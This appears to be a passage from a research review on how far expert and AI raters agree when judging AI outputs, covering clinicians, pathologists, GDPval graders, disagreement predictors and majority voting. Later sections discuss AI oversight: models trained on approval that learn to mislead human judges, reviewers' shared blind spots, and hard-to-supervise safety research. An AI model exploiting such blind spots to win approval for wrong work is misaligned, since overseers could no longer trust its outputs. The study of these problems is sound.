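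One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists read each conversation. In 113 cases two clinicians outvoted the third, and the third was the psychologist in only 7. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have been outvoted in about 38. More training may have brought the psychologists closer to the common standard, but there were only two of them, and they may just have known the form well.

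The form may not be the only reason agreement was higher. The clinicians all work for Spring Health, the company that built VERA-MH, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. They also saw whole conversations instead of single replies, and the chatbots' behaviour varied widely, with 31% of ratings at best practice and 24% at high potential for harm. In a cleaner test, psychiatrists from different hospitals would use the VERA-MH form to grade the 360 replies on which Experts A, B and C disagreed.

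### Pathologists and borderline slides

Breast pathology allows a test of settled methods because pathologists have read the same slides twice. In the first round, 115 American pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a set of 240. They saw one slide per biopsy and had no shared written definitions. In 75.3% of readings, they gave the same diagnosis that three leading specialists had agreed on as the reference.

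At least nine months later, 49 pathologists read their slides again. The table shows how often pathologists agreed with the specialists, with one another and with their own earlier diagnosis. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is an early growth confined to the milk ducts.

| Diagnosis | With the specialists | With one another | With themselves |
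|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Pathologists contradicted their own diagnoses of atypia 47% of the time, not much less often than they contradicted one another (57%). If they had disagreed because each had a settled but different standard, they should have repeated their own diagnoses. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from slides on which a single pathologist could go either way. Tissue changes gradually from benign to cancerous, and atypia lies in the middle, with a boundary on each side.

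Feedback may also contribute. A missed invasive cancer usually becomes apparent in time, but a pathologist may never learn that a diagnosis of atypia was wrong.

Experience made a small difference. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the specialists 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Those with special training or a reputation in breast pathology matched them 79% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, agreement differed by 48 points between atypia and invasive cancer. In HealthBench, disagreement did not reliably differ between medical specialties.

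The three specialists did better on atypia. Their independent first diagnoses matched the later reference 80% of the time, but that reference was their own consensus, which gave them an advantage over the other pathologists. They initially disagreed with each other on a quarter of the slides.

The overall agreement rate of 75.3% would probably be higher in everyday practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, repeats the researchers' warning that they chose relatively difficult specimens. Atypia made up 30% of the test specimens but makes up only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. With 7% atypia and 25% invasive cancer, the same pathologists would have matched the specialists about 86% of the time. This calculation does not account for the possibility that individual slides were also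 harder than usual.

Finer categories create more boundaries for pathologists to disagree about. In *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies*, eight experienced pathologists diagnosed 40 biopsies under several naming systems. In 26 biopsies, at least six of the eight agreed on the broad category of lobular neoplasia, a group of abnormal growths in the milk-producing glands. When they had to choose between two subtypes, at least six agreed on one subtype in 12 biopsies and on the other in 9. Splitting the category thus reduced agreement from 26 biopsies to 21, a smaller drop than one might infer from the separate rates of 30% and 22%. Grading DCIS is also difficult. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (2023) reports kappas from 0.23 to 0.78 for different aspects of the grade, most of them below 0.60.

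The same experts can also agree more closely on one question than on another. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), a study of a microscope for use during breast surgery, two pathologists judged 146 images. Their kappa was 0.94 for whether there was a tumour but only 0.36 for whether the image contained artefacts (flaws produced by the imaging process). Pathologists spend years learning to recognise tumours and presumably had much less practice with the flaws of a new microscope. Raw agreement on artefacts was still 84%, so the kappa was low partly because one answer was much more common than the other.

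### Whole pieces of professional work

Unlike a diagnosis, much of the work that AI systems now do for professionals has no name or definition. For *GDPval*, a test built by OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare finished work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the work, some by AI models and at least one by a human professional. A comparison took over an hour on average.

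Two expert graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A tie from one grader and a preference from the other counted as half an agreement. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 work that had lost to a human version, 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

The graders may have disagreed because they had no fixed weights for accuracy, structure, style and appearance. One model in the test was stronger on accuracy and another on layout, so two competent graders could notice the same qualities and still prefer different versions. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the graders spent an hour on each comparison. Unclear requests are also an unlikely one, since the graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified.

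Graders agreed most about the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to larger differences in quality. Agreement by chance is also higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human version only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons. Agreement of around 80% on a weak model would therefore be little evidence of the graders' skill.

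Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement for each AI model but not for each occupation. It would be useful to know whether, for example, nurses agree more than lawyers, because some occupations have much firmer standards for their documents than others.

### When experts are worth the extra cost

On this evidence, expertise probably reduces disagreement when experts are judging something their profession has taught them to recognise, such as a tumour or a suicide plan. It helps less with items near the boundary between two categories, where even one expert's verdict can change when they judge the same item again. When asked how good something is overall, experts may apply different standards, and their agreement then depends on whether someone has given them a shared one.

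The remedy depends on which of these problems a developer has. A small trial can help identify the problem if it uses experts from several institutions and shows them some items twice. Experts who repeat their own verdicts but contradict one another probably have different standards, so the developer needs to choose one and write it into the rubric. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, as the pathologists did on atypia, setting a standard or hiring more senior experts is unlikely to help much. The developer could instead merge the categories that the experts confuse, or accept that those items have no stable label.

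## Whether contested items can be identified in advance

A developer may know that physicians disagree on 22.5% of HealthBench cases without knowing which ones. Having several physicians grade every case would identify them, but a prediction should make that expense unnecessary.

It is much easier to learn which kinds of task are contested than which items are. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, answering one yes-or-no question per study from a written codebook. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.87 on negative campaigning, 0.75 on taxes and −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. Other results were harder to guess, since they agreed slightly more about moral rhetoric (0.46) than about gun control (0.41). Instead of guessing, a developer can have three people code 100 items from a new task. This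 will give a fair estimate of its disagreement rate, which should also hold for the next 10,000 items of the same kind.

A group average is little help in predicting whether a single item will be contested. Knowing which of HealthBench's seven groups a case belongs to only moves the estimated chance of disagreement from 22.5% to between 19% and 30%.

### Training a predictor on past splits

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, wanted to find patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. They had photographs of retinas that doctors had graded for diabetic damage on a five-point scale. For each photograph with more than one grade, they calculated the chance that two grades drawn at random would differ:

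$$U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $k$. The researchers divided the photographs into low-disagreement and high-disagreement groups, trained a neural network to tell the two apart from the image, and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. The AUC was 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5.

A more obvious method is to train a network to predict the grades and treat a wide spread of predicted grades as a sign of disagreement. This did slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77. Raghu and colleagues prove that it overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the network lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical photographs, but doctors who also know the medical histories unanimously call one group sick and the other healthy. A network that sees only the photographs will put the chance of "sick" at 50%, which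 looks like maximum disagreement even though the doctors agree about every patient. A network trained on past disagreement would predict no disagreement for these photographs.

A second test used photographs that typically had more than ten individual grades, plus a verdict that three doctors had reached by discussion. The researchers ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades lay from that verdict. The network's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with this ranking, about the same as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

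### Results for text

Nobody has matched this on HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas tried simple features such as length and wording, and then embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* reports somewhat better results for offensive, hateful and toxic language. Its predictors estimated the variance of each item's ratings from the text, and the table gives the best rank correlation between estimated and actual variance.

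| Items | Ratings per item | Predictor's input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | at least 2 | Image | AUC 0.78 |
| HealthBench cases | usually 2 | Simple features | AUC 0.58 |
| HealthBench cases | usually 2 | Embeddings | AUC 0.485 |
| Offensive language | about 4 | Text | Correlation 0.39 |
| Hate speech | about 11 | Text | Correlation 0.45 |
| Toxic comments | about 5 | Text | Correlation 0.31 |

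Even the 0.58 slightly overstates how well disagreement can be predicted, because one of the features was the number of graders, and a case with more graders is more likely to split. The embeddings did no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement is easier to predict on standardised image grading, where the difficulty may be visible in the image. In HealthBench, it may depend on how a particular response relates to a particular criterion. The methods also differed, since the retinal predictor was built on a network already trained to grade retinas, while the HealthBench researchers fitted a simple model to a general-purpose embedding.

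Among the three language datasets, prediction worked best on hate speech, although that dataset is by far the smallest. Its items had eleven ratings each, rather than four or five, which gave a steadier measure of spread and so a less noisy target for the predictor. Still, the correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the items' ranks.

In the same study, the predictors scored no better at detecting whether a toxic comment would cause any disagreement than if they had flagged every comment. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are contested with the share of contested comments that are flagged, was 0.92. About 85% of the comments caused some disagreement, so flagging all of them would also score 0.92.

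### What a given AUC is worth

Suppose that 225 of 1,000 items are contested, as in HealthBench, and that a developer can check only 200 of the 1,000 with additional raters. If the developer picks those 200 at random, about 45 of them will be contested.

To calculate what a predictor adds, assume that its scores follow normal curves with equal spread for contested and uncontested items, and that the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

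$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$. An AUC of 0.58 means that $d$ is 0.29, and an AUC of 0.78 means that it is 1.09. The developer checks the 200 items with the highest scores, which are those above the threshold $t$ that solves

$$225\,[1 - \Phi(t - d)] + 775\,[1 - \Phi(t)] = 200$$

The first term is the number of contested items found.

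| Method | Contested items found | Contested items among the 800 left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45 | 180 (22.5%) |
| AUC of 0.58 | 60 | 165 (20.6%) |
| AUC of 0.78 | 106 | 119 (14.9%) |

With an AUC of 0.58, the developer finds 15 more contested items than by chance, and contested items are almost as common among the unchecked items as they were in the full set. With an AUC of 0.78, more than half of the checks find a contested item. Even then, the developer misses 119 of the 225 contested items, so treating the unchecked items as settled would be a mistake.

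### Opposed camps

Ratings can vary without raters taking opposite sides. If five raters score a post 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), they differ only over whether it might be slightly offensive. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* therefore introduces an Opposition Index, which uses the shares of ratings at the low end, in the middle and at the high end of the scale:

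$$\text{Opposition Index} = 2\,\min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}})\,(1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The index is 0 if either end of the scale got no ratings, and 1 if half the raters chose each end. One comment condemned men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three raters considered it inoffensive and two considered it offensive, perhaps because it repeated the insults. Its index is therefore 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Ratings of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 would give 0.24.

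The predictors could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with a moderate amount, but when the index was close to 1, they predicted only about 0.4. The study gives three possible reasons. Such comments are rare, so the predictors had few examples to learn from. A few careless votes can also make raters look divided into camps when they are not. Finally, real camps may come from the raters' politics or experience, which can't be identified from the text, whereas vague wording, a common source of general spread, can be.

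With so few raters, a high index is often due to chance, even if nobody votes carelessly. If 30% of people would call a post offensive and the rest would not, four raters will split 2–2 about 26% of the time. The measured index is then 1, but it would be 0.6 in the whole population, so a prediction below 1 is correct for such a post.

### Warning signs in the wording

A developer without thousands of past ratings might look for simple warning signs instead. Nakamura and colleagues tested six: length, rare words, hedging, pronouns that could refer to several things, negation, and defects such as typos. Only length clearly predicted disagreement among the three coders, who disagreed more on longer texts. This could be chance, since at least one of six features unrelated to disagreement would pass the usual significance test about a quarter of the time. In HealthBench, response length had no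 clear effect on disagreement.

In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), Choi examined sentence structure in language inference. Words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only" change what follows from a sentence. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals bark. Annotators who keep track of this may label items differently from those who don't.

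Choi tested this on 3,113 items with 100 labels each. Hypotheses containing such words were slightly more contested on average. When an item with such a word was randomly paired with one without, the item with the word had more divided labels about 64% of the time. But the difference explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in disagreement between items. A model with 20 structural features reached an AUC of 0.61 for picking out the more contested half. Too few ratings can't explain these weak results, because 100 labels measure an item's disagreement quite precisely. However, the dataset contains only items on which earlier annotators had split 3–2, and prediction might be easier if it included clear cases.

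Nakamura and colleagues suspect that general features fail because disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the coding rule. For example, when a member of parliament thanks a colleague, the words are clear, but coders can disagree about whether a routine courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric. If so, a predictor would need both the rule and the text as input.

### Language models as predictors

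One way to identify contested items in advance is to give several language models the same item and rule and see whether they disagree. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 13 models, measuring disagreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of models that answered yes. On the seven tasks with the highest human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.08 when the three human coders were unanimous and 0.25 when they split. The other seven tasks showed a similar gap.

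Five specialists also coded texts from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed least, but 60% of the time on those where the models disagreed most. This comparison leaves out the 80% of texts in between, so the signal would look weaker across a whole dataset.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. Prompting models to imitate individual experts also produced little variation. Running one model repeatedly is a less dependable way to identify contested items. In the political science tasks, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts that coders disagreed on and 11% of the others. Qwen2.5-7B did so on about 2% of each group.

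Another approach is to ask a model how people would vote. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested 60 combinations of models and prompting methods. Asking for the percentage of annotators who would say yes worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. They also trained two small models on thousands of items with several human votes each. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual variance.

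| Items | Best language model | Best small model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Preferences between chatbot responses | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The small models did better on everything except chatbot preferences, even though the first column favors the language models by showing their best result from 30 combinations. Both did poorly on preferences. Distributional reward models, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 on such data, did not do much better than guessing either. This is unfortunate for developers, who collect preferences between responses more than anything else.

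Models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models on items that strongly divided people. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two types gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way.

Both types' predictions were too one-sided. On the strongly divided items, between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so answering "50%" every time would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points. The language models were wrong by 19 to 29 points on average. Models newer than these, which date from early 2025 or before, may do better. In these tests, though, increasing model size improved predictions of the majority's label more consistently than predictions of disagreement.

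A predictor can also model each annotator separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted how annotators' labels would be distributed, and some also predicted each annotator's label. The overall winner gave a language model as many of an annotator's past labels as possible to predict that annotator's next label, then combined the predictions. The past labels helped a great deal, but demographic information made almost no difference.

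The gains over always guessing the most common answer varied. On sarcasm, the winner's average error was 16% of the scale's range, compared with 24% for guessing. On irony, it got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for guessing. Teams did much better on two datasets labelled entirely by the same four annotators. But the best systems there used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which do not exist for an item that nobody has labelled. All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether these methods work for new annotators.

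### The ceiling set by raters' inconsistency

Some disagreement is impossible to predict from the item because raters contradict themselves. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Suppose each radiologist has a settled view of every X-ray but departs from it at random, with the same probability on each reading. To contradict themselves 20% of the time, they must depart from it on about 11% of readings. Two radiologists would then hold different settled views on only about 8% of X-rays. A predictor that identified all of these X-rays would catch just over a quarter of the disagreements, because the rest would come from random departures.

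Raters are more likely to contradict themselves on borderline items. A predictor can be trained to identify those items, but it cannot predict whether two raters will give different answers on a particular occasion. Two physicians will agree half the time even on a case that divides physicians evenly, so on average they will disagree on at most 100 of any 200 HealthBench cases that a developer chooses.

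That is fewer than the 106 in the triage example, so the example's normal curves are too optimistic for yes-or-no marks from two graders. Prediction would be easiest if physicians were evenly split on 450 of the 1,000 cases and unanimous on the other 550. A predictor that recognised all 450 would then have an AUC of 0.85. If physicians were equally uncertain about all 1,000 cases, no predictor could have an AUC above 0.5.

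A predictor with information about which physicians will grade a case and how each tends to judge can exceed this limit, but only if each physician grades consistently. Based on pathologists' repeat readings of atypia, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the variation their model leaves unexplained. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so it is impossible to say whether better predictors could improve much on 0.58.

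## Whether agreement shows that a judgement is right

A disagreement rate doesn't show whether judges are usually right when they agree. Unless they are, a developer who has found the contested items can't safely treat the rest as settled.

### Disagreement and error

Suppose two judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same probability $p$ of being right. They disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. They therefore disagree 42% of the time whether $p$ is 70% or 30%, because swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged.

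Accuracy matters a great deal when the judges vote. A majority of nine is right if at least five members are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

| Each judge is right | Pairs disagree | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 42% | 90% |
| 60% | 48% | 73% |
| 40% | 48% | 27% |
| 30% | 42% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.1% |

Few people would do worse than chance across a whole task, but people can easily do so on particular items, such as a wrong answer backed by a persuasive argument.

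Agreement is better evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. If two independent judges with 70% accuracy give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 84% of the time. If the question has ten equally likely wrong answers, it is right 98% of the time, because two mistaken judges would rarely choose the same one. Approving an AI's output is usually a yes-or-no question, so agreement between overseers is weaker evidence there.

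### When judges share an error

Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the flaw is well hidden. Two reviewers would disagree 18% of the time on both kinds of item, so disagreement rates can't be used to find the hidden flaws. Average accuracy is 74%. A developer who assumed that reviewers' errors were independent would expect a majority vote of nine reviewers to be right on 94% of items, but it would be right on only 80%.

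A larger panel would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right, which is one fifth here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine AI models from seven model families. The models labelled 1,000 language inference items, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority choice of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about

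$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones.

Kohli estimates that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which suggests that people share fewer errors than models do. But an answer counts as wrong only if it differs from the majority of the 100 people, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. Some of the models' "errors" may also be correct answers that most people missed. That can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only two independent votes on a set of preference pairs with known answers.

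### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why overseers might share errors of this kind. It examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether future AI systems are safe, while people check the results.

A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as with deciding what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, though few people could write down exact rules for doing so. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

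Disagreement can therefore show that a task is fuzzy, but not that it is hard to supervise. If everyone's judgement is flawed in the same way, reviewers will agree. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A survey of physicists in 1880 would presumably have found little disagreement about it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea.

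The aether shows that experts can agree on something false, though not how often they do. Physicists could correct their belief in it because experiments eventually exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety cannot rely on this, because a developer might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system.

### Training for approval

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training makes shared errors more common. An AI trained on human approval learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss.

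A simple filter has the same effect. Suppose 200 AI-written reports each contain one error. A reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing the error in half of the reports and a 10% chance in the other half. If the developer keeps only the reports that one reviewer approves, 20 with conspicuous errors and 90 with hidden ones will remain. A second reviewer would have noticed the error in 45% of the original reports but will notice it in only 23% of the remaining ones. Two reviewers would have disagreed on 25% of the original reports but will disagree on 21% of the remaining ones. Agreement would therefore improve slightly, even though the share of errors a reviewer notices would fall by about half.

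AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI doing research that tests whether another model is deceptive and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on training for approval, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model in place of human judges. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. They approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward model, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. The model's accuracy barely improved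 in either case.

If judges were independent and all wrong answers equally convincing, the rise from 41% to 65% would hardly change how often two judges disagree about a wrong answer (48% before and 45% after). But a majority of nine judges would approve 83% of wrong answers, up from 29%.

These results have a serious weakness. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the stories at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound persuasive but has little chance to learn to be right. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human judgements. They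 accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, but think the experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

Wen and colleagues also had computer science students judge programs, and this evidence about the judges depends less on how the model was trained. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, but a student's verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing linking two students' verdicts, their correlation would be about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), so the students must have shared something else.

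The students probably relied on the same easy checks. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Most of them would wrongly accept a program that fails only on unusual inputs. Checking code is a crisp task in principle, but these students had only ten minutes per program.

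### Reviewers who passed flawed work

Experts also miss errors in work from an AI that was not specially trained to persuade them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smaller ones.

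If experts miss errors independently, a majority of three would catch 41% of them, slightly fewer than one expert alone, because a single expert catches fewer than half. Flagging every rating that at least one of the three objects to would catch 82% of errors, but would also flag 27% of correct ratings.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) studied AI agents that analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed the design of each of 40 analyses and mostly found no major errors. Opposite answers to one question can't both be right, so a sound method did not guarantee a correct conclusion. But the reviewers did not agree closely with each other (Gwet's AC1 was 0.30).

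Reviewers can also all miss the same error when a question has a clear answer, such as whether a cited paper exists. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found citations of nonexistent work in nearly 300 papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most of the reviewers probably never looked up the references. These counts don't show how often reviewers catch false citations, because they leave out any papers that reviewers rejected for that reason.

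AI reviewers have shared blind spots too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what should be there.

Even expert opinions on mathematical proofs can change. In February 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians. The Sociable reports that the company's chief scientist, citing expert feedback, believed at least six were correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that five were likely correct and that another, which had seemed correct, was wrong.

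### The case for consensus

Consensus is often still the best evidence available, since the usual alternative is one person's opinion. A majority is wrong only when at least half its members are wrong, so however strongly their errors are correlated, it cannot be wrong more than twice as often as they are on average. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives this bound for combinations of predictive models, and it also applies to people. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of items on average, their majority is wrong on at most 20%. If they are wrong on 40%, the limit is 80%, which offers little reassurance.

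Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested whether people who agree with the group are also more accurate, using tasks with known answers. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve golfers putted towards targets. The researchers ranked people by how close they came to the group's average response, and separately by how accurate they were. The two rankings were highly correlated on both tasks. A measure that rewards people for answering consistently and telling different problems apart had a weaker correlation with accuracy in arithmetic (0.46).

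The students could all do arithmetic, and their errors cancel in the average if some guess too high and others too low. If they had all rounded the numbers down before multiplying, the average would have been too low, and the most accurate student might have looked like the worst. Weiss and colleagues recognise this possibility and describe consensus as a "silver standard" for groups that know what they are doing. On a hard-to-supervise task, it is uncertain whether the group knows what it is doing.

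### Looking for a wrong majority

Votes alone can't show that the majority is wrong, but reviewers may also know something about how other people vote. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more common than people predicted.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains why this can work. People's predictions draw on what they know about how others would vote if the truth were different. Suppose half of all reports are flawed, and reviewers know that 90% of them approve a sound report and 70% approve a flawed one. A reviewer who finds a report convincing puts the chance that it is sound at 56% and expects 81% of reviewers to approve. A reviewer who finds it unconvincing puts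 the chance at 25% and expects 75% to approve. If the report is actually flawed, 70% approve it, while the average prediction is

$$0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.75 \approx 0.79$$

Approval is less common than predicted, so the method correctly rejects the report even though the majority approve it. For a sound report, 90% approve and the average prediction is 81%, so the method accepts it.

The method fails if reviewers overestimate their ability to catch errors. If they believe that only 20% of them would approve a flawed report, the average prediction for the same report falls to 62%. The actual approval rate of 70% then exceeds the prediction, so the method confirms the wrong majority. Reviewers are most likely to misjudge their ability when an AI makes unfamiliar kinds of error. If 90% of reviewers approve a report whether or not it is flawed, no way of counting their votes will reveal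 the flaw.

The method also needs many reviewers, because the difference between 70% and 79% is less than one vote on a panel of nine. For this reason, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used a modified version to combine marks from three AI models and treated the results as exploratory.

Results for panels of AI models are not encouraging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the surprisingly popular answer is right less often than the majority's, though an inverted version of the method does better than both. Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate models, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses what happened during a debate between AI models to decide when to overturn their majority.

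Another approach is to search for a specific error that someone can check, since one confirmed error in a proof outweighs any number of approvals. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI component proposes errors and another tests whether they are real and serious. In all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes a number theory draft that had passed 12 rounds of review by leading AI models before OSVerify found an error. Liu works on such systems and selected these examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

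A developer can also plant known errors among real items and measure how many the reviewers catch. This tests accuracy directly, though the catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to notice than the AI's own.

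## Where additional human ratings do most good

Collecting extra human ratings for the items that people disagree about most is roughly the right choice if a developer wants to estimate the average quality of an AI system's outputs, but it can waste money if the aim is to train a reward model or catch dangerous outputs.

### Estimating average quality

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average approval rate of 1,000 answers and can buy 3,000 yes-or-no ratings. Two raters disagree 10% of the time on the 800 answers in Group A and 40% of the time on the 200 answers in Group B.

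Let $N_g$ be the number of items in group $g$, $N$ the number in all groups, $n_g$ the number of ratings the group gets, and $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of different raters' verdicts on the same item. If every item gets rated and each group counts according to its size, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\sum_g \left(\frac{N_g}{N}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

If a rating in group $g$ costs $c_g$ dollars, spending one more dollar there lowers the variance by about

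$$\frac{N_g^2\,\sigma_g^2}{N^2\,n_g^2\,c_g}$$

With the best allocation, an extra dollar does the same amount of good in every group, since otherwise the developer could improve the estimate by moving money between groups. Setting the reductions equal gives

$$n_g \propto \frac{N_g\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{c_g}}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For yes-or-no ratings, $\sigma_g^2$ is half the pairwise disagreement rate, so $\sigma_g$ is about 0.22 in group A and 0.45 in group B. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 179 and 89. If all ratings cost the same, group A should therefore get 2,000 ratings (2.5 per item) and group B 1,000 (5 per item).

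The table compares this with two alternatives. The last three columns show standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Ratings per item, A | Ratings per item, B | Error in the average | Error for one item in A | Error for one item in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 | 3 | 0.52 | 13 | 26 |
| Neyman | 2.5 | 5 | 0.49 | 14 | 20 |
| Proportional to disagreement | 1.9 | 7.5 | 0.52 | 16 | 16 |

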